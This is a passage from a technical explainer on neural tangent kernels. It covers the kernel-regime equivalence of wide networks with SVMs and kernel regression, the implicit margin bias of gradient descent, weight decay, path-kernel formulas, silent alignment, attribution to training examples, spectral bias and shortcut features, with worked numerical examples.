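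| λ > 0 | log(1 + exp(−yf)) | Penalised kernel logistic regression |

### A third training example

In the earlier example of a wide ReLU network with two inputs at right angles, regression and the SVM give the same answer. Both inputs lie on the margin, so the SVM also must output exactly +1 and −1. Its coefficients are 1.189 and −1.189, as long as C is at least 1.189.

We now add a third input with label +1, which is 1.5 times as long as the others and lies 30 degrees from the first and 120 degrees from the second. This network has no biases, so its kernel is proportional to the length of each input. The new input's kernel values are 1.202 with the first input, −0.043 with the second and 2.25 with itself. The two-example SVM gives the new input an output of 1.189 × (1.202 + 0.043) ≈ 1.48. This is beyond the margin on the correct side, so the third coefficient is zero and the SVM does not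 change.

Regression has to bring the output for the third input down to exactly 1. Solving the three equations gives coefficients of 1.985, −1.344 and −0.642. The third is negative even though its label is positive, because regression treats being too far on the correct side as an error. The boundary between the first two inputs, where the output changes sign, moves from 45 to about 49 degrees from the first input. The norm ‖β‖ rises from 1.54 to 1.64, so the margin 2/‖β‖ narrows from 1.30 to 1.22.

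Hinge loss without a penalty gives yet another solution. If the output starts at zero, gradient flow ends with coefficients of 0.834, −1.120 and 0.286. The third example contributed before its output reached 1, and without a penalty nothing removes that contribution. All three examples are classified correctly with a margin of at least 1, but the norm is 1.56, slightly above the SVM's 1.54. The table therefore lists λ → 0 for the hard-margin SVM instead of λ = 0.

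### Does the penalty term survive?

The term −f(x) in the network's equation depends on a change of variables. Under NTK scaling, training adjusts the output weights a, not W = a/√m. The penalty ½‖W‖² equals ‖a‖²/(2m), so its gradient with respect to a is a/m. The penalty therefore adds only −f(x)/m to the change in the output, a contribution that vanishes as the width m grows.

Training W directly restores the full penalty term, but it also removes the factor 1/√m from the output's derivative with respect to the output weights. The contribution of these weights to the tangent kernel then grows in proportion to m, so the kernel no longer converges to the NTK. Reducing the learning rate for W by a factor of m corrects the kernel but shrinks the penalty term back to −f(x)/m.

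A stronger penalty, ½‖a‖², does produce −f(x) under NTK scaling, but every output weight then decays at rate 1. The part of the kernel that comes from training the hidden weights is proportional to aⱼ², so it shrinks as exp(−2t). The remaining part is at first the kernel of a network with a frozen hidden layer.

A penalty on only the output weights also fails to constrain the function a ReLU network computes. Doubling the hidden weights of a two-layer network and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged but divides the penalty by four. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small, so the network's objective has no minimum, whereas the SVM's objective has exactly one.

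Chen and colleagues tested their result on 128 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 10,000 and an SVM with the corresponding NTK, subtracting the network's initial output so that both started from zero. The hinge losses and the outputs on two randomly chosen images stayed close together during training. A network of width 900 matched the SVM less closely. With a penalty strength of 0.001 and the larger of their step sizes, 0.1, the penalty reduced the SVM's output by only one part in 10,000 at each step. The experiment therefore mainly tests the hinge-loss term, unless training lasts thousands of steps.

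They also bound the difference between a finite-width network and its kernel machine by a quantity of order ln m/(λ√m), with the other constants held fixed. The bound assumes that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values, and that the loss has a bounded derivative that changes at a bounded rate. It does not cover the SVM, because the derivative of the hinge loss jumps at the margin. Squared losses have unbounded derivatives unless the outputs stay in a bounded range. Of the losses in the table, only logistic loss meets both conditions on the loss for all outputs.

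### A penalty that gives the SVM

The linearised model's coefficient vector is β = θ − θ₀, the change in the weights since initialisation. The SVM's penalty ½‖β‖² therefore becomes ½‖θ − θ₀‖², applied to all the weights.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that this penalty keeps a wide network close to its linearised model throughout training. The gap between the two is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers cross-entropy and other convex losses with suitable bounds on their gradients, but it requires the loss to have two continuous derivatives, which again excludes hinge loss.

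The SVM equivalence still holds with this penalty, despite the kink in the hinge loss. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so with penalty strength λ the weights can move at most √(2L(θ₀)/λ) from their start. This distance does not grow with width, so for smooth nonlinearities the kernel becomes constant throughout the region that training can reach as width increases. Because hinge loss is convex, small differences between the network and the linearised SVM do not build up over time. However, this argument guarantees a slower rate of convergence between the two than Plenk and colleagues prove for smooth losses.

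With this penalty, the final output is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢΘ(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the random initial function. The network becomes an ordinary SVM only if f₀ is zero. Otherwise the SVM learns a correction to f₀, which remains in the final predictor. In Chen and colleagues' equation, by contrast, the penalty pulls the output towards zero and the effect of f₀ fades as exp(−t).

### Robustness certificates

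The choice of loss and penalty also affects how much an input can change before its predicted class does. Chen and colleagues compute a certificate, a number δ such that changing every pixel by at most δ cannot change the class. Such a change moves an image with d pixels by at most √d·δ, which limits how much its length and its angle to each training image can change. This gives a range for every kernel value. They use the least favourable value in each range to bound the output, then search for the largest δ at which the bound still guarantees the class.

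For the digits 0 and 1, the average certificate was 0.000033 for kernel regression without a penalty and 0.0081 for the SVM, 244 times as large. But adding a ridge penalty raised the regression certificate to 0.0052 at λ = 10, 0.020 at λ = 100 and 0.026 at λ = 1,000. At λ = 1,000, the regression's test accuracy was 99.76%, compared with 99.95% for the SVM. The penalty therefore matters at least as much as the choice between hinge and squared loss. A small certificate also does not prove that a classifier is fragile, because the method uses the worst kernel value for each training image separately, even if no single altered image could produce all of those values.

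Chen and colleagues also applied a standard method, interval bound propagation, to networks of finite width. On 100 test images, the average certificate it produced fell from 0.0074 at width 1,000 to 0.0003 at width 1,000,000. The SVM that represents infinite width had a certificate of 0.0081. They attribute the fall to the method, whose intervals widen with the square root of the network's width. The SVM's certificate applies to a finite network only if the two models' outputs stay close throughout the region around the image.

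### Logistic loss

The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−yf)) keeps falling as an example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. If the model can separate the two classes, it can always reduce the loss by scaling up its outputs, so no finite parameters minimise it. A linearised network with a positive definite NTK matrix can separate any labelling of its training set.

For a linear model with weights w, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data gives

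w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of w, which determines the predicted classes, therefore converges to that of the SVM without any penalty.

This happens because an example's push on the weights is about exp(−yf) once its output is large. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, dominate the gradient. In the three-example problem, the SVM's values of yf are 1, 1 and 1.48. When these values are multiplied by log t, the pushes are about t⁻¹, t⁻¹ and t⁻¹·⁴⁸, up to constant factors. At t = 1,000,000 the third example has roughly 1/770 of the influence of the others.

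The direction converges slowly, though. The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this could explain why classifiers keep improving long after they have fitted every training label.

By the same theorem, a wide network in the kernel regime should converge towards an SVM with the NTK. But the weights have to move a distance of about ‖ŵ‖ log t, and the network stays nearly linear only while this distance is small compared with √m. If we fix the training time, a wide enough network follows its linearised model, but a network of fixed width eventually leaves the kernel regime if we keep training it. By this rough estimate, the time it takes to leave grows exponentially with √m.

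Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the tangent kernel of fully connected and residual ReLU networks must eventually move away from the NTK. If it stayed close forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive and the loss would go to zero. The outputs would then grow without limit, and so would the weights and the kernel, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close to the NTK.

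The theorem guarantees that, at some point in training, the tangent kernel differs from the NTK by at least λ₀/(2n²) for some pair of inputs, where n is the number of training examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. This minimum does not depend on width, but it is tiny for large datasets, and for 60,000 examples it is λ₀ divided by 7.2 billion. The kernel changed much more than this in experiments. Yu and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and the kernel values at three chosen inputs kept growing.

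Plenk and colleagues repeated this task with two changes that give the loss a finite minimum. One was label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. A target of 0.9, for example, makes the best output ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. The kernel then settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. The other change was a penalty of strength 0.01 on the distance from the initial weights, which kept the kernel almost constant, even at a modest width.

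### Which margin does a network maximise?

Networks that leave the kernel regime can still maximise a margin, but generally not that of the NTK. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^q, as in ReLU networks with q layers of weights and no biases. Since larger weights increase every output, Lyu and Li measure the normalised margin,

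minᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ; θ)/‖θ‖^q.

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases under gradient flow. The norm of the weights grows without limit, at order (log t)^(1/q).

The network f(x) = abx with one example, x = 1 and y = 1, shows the effect. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.1, where the normalised margin is 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.10. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a and b get closer as they grow. When a reaches 3, b is about 2.83 and the normalised margin is 0.499, close to its maximum of 0.5. By then the tangent kernel has grown from 1.01 to 17.

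Lyu and Li prove that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear model, but not for a deep network, because its constraints are not convex in the weights.

They also show that the limiting direction solves a hard-margin SVM problem whose kernel is the tangent kernel at that direction. Under the first-order conditions, the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) for the examples on the margin, as in an SVM solution. But the kernel depends on the labels through training, so we cannot compute it first and then use it to find the classifier.

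In Lyu and Li's experiments, margins grew slowly. With a constant step size, a convolutional network trained on MNIST reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but the training loss had to fall below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) identify more precisely which margin a two-layer network maximises. Their network has the factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, so its features can change even at infinite width (the mean-field limit). When both layers train, the classifier maximises the margin relative to the variation norm. The result is an SVM when only the output layer trains, because the margin is then maximised relative to a kernel's norm.

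A ReLU neuron contributes cσ(⟨u, x⟩), where u has length 1 and c = a‖w‖. As in the two-weight example with weight decay, the smallest possible value of ½(a² + ‖w‖²) for a given c is |c|. Penalising the squared weights of both layers is therefore equivalent to penalising Σ|cⱼ|, whereas with fixed hidden weights the penalty is proportional to Σcⱼ². If k identical neurons each have c = 1/k, the sum of absolute values is 1 for any k, while the sum of squares is 1/k. The kernel's norm therefore favours spreading a function over many neurons, while the variation norm allows a few useful neurons to contribute most of it.

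Chizat and Bach prove that the limit maximises this margin globally, which is stronger than Lyu and Li's first-order conditions. They assume that the initial neurons cover every direction and that training converges in direction, and they leave proving this convergence as an open problem. The theorem covers the squared ReLU but not ReLU itself, because of its kink, though their experiments with ReLU networks support the prediction. It gives no bounds on the required width or training time. In their setting, the kernel regime is an early phase of training that occurs when the initial weights have a large variance.

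The result also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends Lyu and Li's result to other forms of steepest descent, such as sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Each form tends to increase the margin relative to its own measure of weight size. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes which solution a linear model approaches.

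### Weight decay

Ordinary weight decay adds the penalty ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, so it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. A wide network's initial weight vector has a large norm, so shrinking it by even 10% moves the weights far outside the region where the kernel is constant.

In an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, every weight shrinks as exp(−λt), so the tangent kernel is exp(−2λt)Θ. For squared loss, the output on a training example changes at the rate

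df(x)/dt = −2λf(x) − exp(−2λt) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the residual on example i. Consider the original two-example problem with λ = 0.01. If the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, the output on the first input rises from zero to about 0.97 by t = 10, as in a linear model with a small penalty. The kernel then becomes too weak to balance the decay. The output falls to 0.60 at t = 187 and 0.20 at t = 302, and eventually to zero.

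*On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) derives this behaviour and finds that early training still follows the linear model closely. A network of finite width need not end at zero, because the infinite-width equations stop being accurate once the kernel and the output become small. (Such a late departure from the kernel regime is one proposed explanation for grokking, in which test accuracy improves long after a network has fitted its training data.)

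When training with weight decay does settle at nonzero weights, the result again resembles a kernel machine. At a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, λθ = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ). Taking the inner product with ∇f(x; θ) gives, for the same class of networks that Lyu and Li study,

f(x) = −(1/(qλ)) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢΘ_final(x, xᵢ),

where Θ_final is the tangent kernel at the end of training. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds such solutions even at infinite width, using a scaling that preserves feature learning. With hinge loss, only the support vectors contribute, just as in an SVM, but the kernel is one that the network learned from the labels. *ImpMIA* (2025), which aims to detect whether an example was part of a network's training set, points out the close match between this condition for the weights and those for a maximum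 margin.

Weight decay can also increase the margin. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports that, in experiments with wide two-layer networks, normalised margins and test accuracy both rose as weight decay increased through a moderate range. With much stronger decay, the networks fitted the training data less well and test accuracy fell.

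## Is every network trained by gradient descent a kernel machine?

When training with weight decay converges, a ReLU network without biases is a weighted sum of values of its own final tangent kernel. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes a much broader claim, covering any differentiable model of any width or architecture, with or without weight decay. The formula behind the claim is correct, but it does not describe a kernel machine in the usual sense. More narrowly, some networks that learn features do end up close to kernel regression with the kernel they have learned.

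### The path kernel

Without a penalty, gradient flow changes the output at x at the rate −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ), where ℓ′ᵢ is again the loss derivative on example i. Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

This is exact at any width, and each term is the contribution of one training example. Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up along the path of training,

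P(x, z) = ∫₀ᵀ Θₜ(x, z) dt.

It is symmetric and positive semi-definite, because a sum of kernels is a kernel. Multiplying and dividing each contribution by P(x, xᵢ) gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ(x) = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ).

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between example i and the query x. If the tangent kernel stays constant during training, as in the infinite-width limit, it cancels and leaves an unweighted average over time. The coefficients then don't depend on x, so the formula describes an ordinary kernel machine.

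If the kernel changes during training, the coefficients generally depend on x. Suppose a model has one training example and an initial output of zero, and −ℓ′ is 1 during the first unit of time and 0.5 during the second. For one query, the tangent kernel with the training example is 1 during the first unit and 3 during the second. For another query, it is 3 and then 1. The path kernel P is 4 for both, but the outputs are 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A kernel machine with kernel P and this one training example would have to give both queries the same output.

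Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the coefficients and the initial term depend on x, but argues that the coefficients still act like the example weights in an SVM. However, the definition of a kernel machine is restrictive because its coefficients are constant, so n numbers determine the whole function. If the coefficients can vary with x, the form alone does not restrict f wherever P(x, x₁) is not zero, because we can set a₁(x) = f(x)/P(x, x₁) and the other coefficients to zero.

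The kernel also cannot be used to predict what a network will learn, because it is known only after training. Computing P for a new input requires the network's gradients at that input along the entire training path, and that path depends on the labels. This objection depends partly on how a kernel machine is defined, since Domingos allows the kernel to be learned. The varying coefficients are a problem whether or not the definition allows a learned kernel.

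### Attempts to repair the formula

Chen and colleagues obtain constant coefficients by moving the size of the loss derivative into the kernel. With hinge or logistic loss, the derivative never changes sign, and without a penalty the formula becomes

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ yᵢQ(x, xᵢ), where Q(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ |ℓ′ᵢ(t)|Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

The coefficients are now just the labels, but Q is generally not symmetric, because it uses the loss derivative of only its second input. Suppose the tangent kernel between two training inputs stays at 0.5, and |ℓ′| totals 2 over training for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Then Q(x₁, x₂) is 2.5 and Q(x₂, x₁) is 1. Chen and colleagues note that Q is a valid kernel only while |ℓ′ᵢ| is constant, as it is early in training with hinge loss. An asymmetric function cannot be an inner product of feature vectors, so the usual theory of kernel machines does not apply to it.

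Using the gradient of the loss at both inputs restores the symmetry. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) does this with a "loss path kernel", the inner product of two examples' loss gradients added up along the training path. By the chain rule, the loss on any labelled example falls by the sum of its kernel values with the training examples, up to a constant factor, so the coefficients are constant too. But the resulting machine gives the loss on a labelled example rather than a prediction for an unlabelled one, which makes it useful for bounding test error.

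Real training also takes finite steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, replace the integral with a sum over steps, which leaves an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove this error. During one step of size η, the weights move in a straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁, in a direction that depends only on the training gradients at θₛ. The output at x therefore changes by exactly

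−η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ⟨g(x), ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)⟩,

where g(x) is the average of ∇f(x; θ) along the line. This expression treats queries and training inputs differently, so it is not symmetric either. Bell and colleagues make it symmetric by marking each input as one or the other and using a different feature map for each kind. As a result, a query identical to a training input can have different kernel values from it.

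This construction gives a separate kernel machine for every training step. These combine into a single machine if the loss derivatives stay constant. Bell and colleagues keep them constant for cross-entropy by treating the final log-softmax, which turns outputs into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative is always −1. All the training examples then have the same coefficient, so only the kernel distinguishes them. That kernel can change a great deal during training, even in very wide networks, because the softmax makes the output nonlinear.

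The formula reproduced the outputs of a small ReLU network on artificial data to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, evaluating the query's gradient only once per step gave a poor match. Bell and colleagues obtained an accurate match by averaging the gradient over 200 points within each step.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The extended version describes the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size η, and requires smooth activations. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) adds a correction for finite steps, in which the loss Hessian reweights the inner product of the gradients. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, this correction is ηh/2 times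 the original term. Full-batch training often reaches the edge of stability, where h is about 2/η in the sharpest direction. The correction in that direction is then about as large as the original term, so an expansion in small steps is least reliable there.

### Does the formula rule out learned representations?

Domingos concludes that his result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data. He argues that a network relies on predefined features, namely the gradients of a predefined function, and that "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space".

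But this argument would apply to any trained model. The formula for ∇f(x; θ) is fixed in advance, but its values depend on the weights θ, which training sets using the labels. The same is true of hidden-layer activations, and learning a representation normally means finding weights that produce useful activations.

The part of the tangent kernel that comes from training a linear output layer is the inner product of the network's hidden representations of two inputs, so it changes when training brings the representations of two images closer together. A kernel learned from data is also a representation, since it determines which inputs the model treats as similar. *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels* (2019) had already described training in these terms. It shows that when gradient flow stops, the remaining error is orthogonal to every function in the final kernel's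 function space.

Domingos's conclusion is right for networks whose kernel stays fixed. His formula holds whether or not the kernel changes, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular network has learned a representation.

### Does it limit extrapolation?

Domingos also suggests that the formula helps explain why deep networks can fail on inputs far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues examined this idea by training a network to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple rule solves this task by moving along each row of pixels and switching between outside and inside at every boundary point. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network widely used in image processing, on 10,000 images. The overlap between its output and the correct shape (the area of their intersection divided by the area of their union) reached 99.8%, but it was 51% on a much more complicated shape.

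They take this as support for Domingos's view that a network only interpolates between known examples. But some of their other networks did extrapolate. One small network, designed so that it could represent the switching rule, was trained on one-dimensional sequences with 10 boundary points and had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on sequences with 20. Narrower versions learned the rule only when they started close to a solution that Courtois and colleagues had worked out by hand. In a simplified task, when sequences had more than two boundary points, networks trained with Adam stayed accurate outside the training set, but those trained with full-batch gradient descent did not.

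Versions of the path-kernel formula cover both the successes and the failures, so the formula does not explain these differences. How far a network extrapolates depends on which inputs are similar under its kernel, and these can be far apart. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be close in gradient space however far apart they are.

### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, asked whether a network whose kernel changes substantially can still end up as kernel regression with its final kernel,

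f(x) ≈ k_∞(x)ᵀ**Θ**_∞⁻¹y,

where **Θ**_∞ is the final kernel matrix on the training set and k_∞(x) lists the final kernel's values between x and the training inputs. This predictor has constant coefficients and a symmetric kernel. It fails to be a kernel machine only because the kernel was not fixed in advance.

They found that this happens if the kernel changes shape early, while the outputs are still close to zero, and afterwards changes only in size. From then on, **Θ**ₜ = g(t)**Θ**_∞ for some growing number g(t), and with squared loss the residuals follow

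dr/dt = −g(t)**Θ**_∞r.

If we measure time by the running total of g, this is the equation for a fixed kernel, so training ends at the kernel regression solution for Θ_∞. Atanasov and colleagues call the effect silent alignment, because the kernel adapts to the task before the loss falls noticeably. The two-weight network f(x) = abx is a trivial case, since its kernel, (a² + b²)xz, can change only in size.

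Small initial weights allow a kernel to align in this way. Atanasov and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network with initial weights of scale σ. The inputs are whitened, so they have the same variance in every direction, and the target is s⟨β, x⟩, where β has length 1. The kernel aligns with β in a time of order 1/s, while the loss starts to fall only after a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²). With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the time before the loss falls but does not delay the alignment. The final kernel is proportional to ⟨x, z⟩ + ⟨β, x⟩⟨β, z⟩, which gives the direction β twice the weight of any other.

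With unwhitened data, the weights first turn towards Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. They then have to turn back towards β while the loss is falling. For example, if two input directions have variances of 10 and 1, and β weights them equally, the early direction is 39 degrees away from β. The kernel is then still changing shape as the network fits the data, which generally breaks the argument. (A linear network still ends at kernel regression with its final kernel, but for a different reason.)

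To track the kernel's shape in experiments, Atanasov and colleagues use the kernel-target alignment,

yᵀ**K**y/(‖**K**‖_F‖y‖²),

where ‖**K**‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the kernel matrix **K**. The alignment does not depend on the kernel's size. It is 1 if **K** is proportional to yyᵀ, so that two examples have a positive kernel value when their ±1 labels agree and a negative one when they differ. For 1,000 examples and a kernel that treats them all as unrelated, it is about 0.03.

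In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, the alignment levelled off at about time 50, while the loss and the kernel's size began to change only at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. For a small residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the final kernel's predictions also correlated strongly with the network's. The match was weaker on unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, though the final kernel still predicted a network's outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

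Weight decay provides another route to the same kind of predictor. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, study infinitely wide networks that learn features. With squared loss, weight decay of strength λ and a network whose output scales as the power q of its weights, the final predictor is

f(x) = k_∞(x)ᵀ(**Θ**_∞ + λqI)⁻¹y.

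This is kernel ridge regression with the learned kernel. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that the matrix **Θ** + λqI is invertible even when the kernel matrix is not.

Lauditi and colleagues checked the prediction with a two-layer network of width 5,000, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images. The formula described the network's test outputs well with weight decay but not without it. Weight decay makes the influence of the initial weights fade as exp(−λt), whereas without it that influence can persist to the end of training. Silent alignment avoids the same problem by starting with small weights. Lauditi and colleagues say there is still no complete theory of when the final kernel reproduces a trained network.

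### Attributing predictions to training examples

The most direct use of the path formula is to divide a prediction among the training examples. Each example contributes −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, and the contributions sum to the change in the output since initialisation. The decomposition holds even though the coefficients depend on the query.

Bell and colleagues examined such contributions from training examples in a network trained to separate three clusters of points. The contributions did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs, and some examples near the decision boundary contributed slightly more than others in their class. Most contributions seemed to reflect an overall change in the network's representation, so no short list of similar examples explained a prediction.

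An example's contribution to a prediction also differs from the effect of removing that example. In the earlier worked example, a wide ReLU network trained on two inputs at right angles predicts 0.39 at a point 30 degrees from the first. The first example contributes 0.95 and the second −0.56. If we remove the second example and retrain, the prediction rises by only 0.41, to 0.80, because the first example's coefficient shrinks when it no longer has to offset the second's negative contribution. This happens even with a fixed kernel. In networks that learn features, removing an example can also change the kernel.

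The exact calculation also takes a lot of computing resources, because it needs the weights at every training step and a separate gradient for every training example. In 2020, Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed TracIn, a less demanding approximation that adds up inner products of loss gradients at a few saved checkpoints. In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, which linearises the trained network around its final weights, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the results over several networks. They tested how well attribution scores predicted the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the data. TRAK's scores predicted these outputs much more accurately than TracIn's, but still far from perfectly.

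## What can a fixed kernel learn, and what can it not?

The NTK limits what a network can learn in the kernel regime, but the range is very wide. *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation* (2019) proves that linearised two-layer networks with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any accuracy.

Such results need biases, or an extra input that always equals 1. The ReLU network in the earlier worked example has neither. On inputs of equal length, we can write its kernel as

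t/2 + [√(1 − t²) + 2t arcsin t]/2π,

where t is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The first term produces linear functions of x, and the second produces even functions, which have the same value at x and −x. With this kernel, no amount of data is enough to learn the cubic part of x₁³. Adding biases removes the problem.

Approximation theorems do not establish how many examples a kernel machine needs to learn a function. For many simple functions of high-dimensional inputs, it needs impractically many, while a network that changes its features needs far fewer.

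### Eigenvalues rank functions by difficulty

The eigenvectors of a kernel matrix are patterns of errors on one training set. To describe learning on new inputs, we need the corresponding functions. An eigenfunction φ of the kernel K satisfies

E[K(x, z)φ(z)] = λφ(x),

where the average is over a random input z. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the kernel. With n examples, the values of φ on the training set are close to an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue nλ, provided n is large enough. Under gradient flow, the error along φ then shrinks roughly as exp(−nλt).

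Eigenvalues also determine how much data it takes to learn a function. If each φᵢ has a mean square of 1, the function Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ has squared norm ‖β‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ, so components with smaller eigenvalues add more to the norm for the same coefficient. With n examples, kernel ridge regression recovers about nλ/(nλ + κ) of the component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the effective penalty. It recovers half of the component when n = κ/λ, so for a fixed κ, an eigenvalue 100 times smaller requires 100 times as many examples.

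The tendency to learn functions with large eigenvalues first is called spectral bias. On spread-out inputs, these are the simplest functions. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer network trained on such inputs at first makes almost the same predictions as a linear model. In one experiment with 50 input coordinates and 20,000 training examples, their losses were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. When only the hidden layer trains, the theorem requires a width only slightly above the number of input coordinates, and the network may leave the kernel regime later.

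*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that in the kernel regime, performance depends on how well this fixed ranking matches the target. A network that learns features can improve the match, because its kernel adapts to the target during training.

### Shortcut features

The easiest function to learn may rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, water in the background can be a shortcut when it appears in most training photographs of waterbirds. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, identify such features with the eigenfunctions of the NTK that have the largest eigenvalues.

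Their proof covers linear networks, whose NTK is proportional to ⟨x, z⟩, and clustered training data. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to one cluster and 10% to another, the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1 in every direction. The projections of x onto the two means are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the network learns the majority cluster's feature five times as fast as the minority cluster's.

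The imbalance between the two features persists after training. With squared loss, their optimal coefficients have sizes 0.9/1 = 0.9 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the variance within the clusters were 0.001, the coefficient sizes would be 0.999 and 0.990, so the lasting preference comes from the spread of the data as well as the imbalance.

Lim and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. In one dataset, a small patch in the corner appeared on 95% of the digits 0 to 4 and only 5% of the digits 5 to 9. The parts of a convolutional network's output with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the patch. On photographs of birds and of celebrities, the tangent kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, aligned more closely with shortcut labels than with the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this comparison partly confirms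 what they already knew the network had learned.

### How many examples a kernel needs

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, we can work out the ranking exactly. The NTK of a fully connected network with normally distributed initial weights is rotation-invariant at any depth, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. Its eigenfunctions are therefore the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k that is orthogonal, on the sphere, to every polynomial of lower degree.

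All harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, because a rotation can turn any direction into any other. The eigenvalues of a kernel with K(x, x) = 1 add up to 1, so if there are B harmonics of degree k, each has an eigenvalue of at most 1/B. When d is large, B is about dᵏ/k!, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a formula for the exact number.

| Degree | Harmonics for d = 10 | Harmonics for d = 100 |
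|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 54 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 210 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 660 | 4,416,225 |

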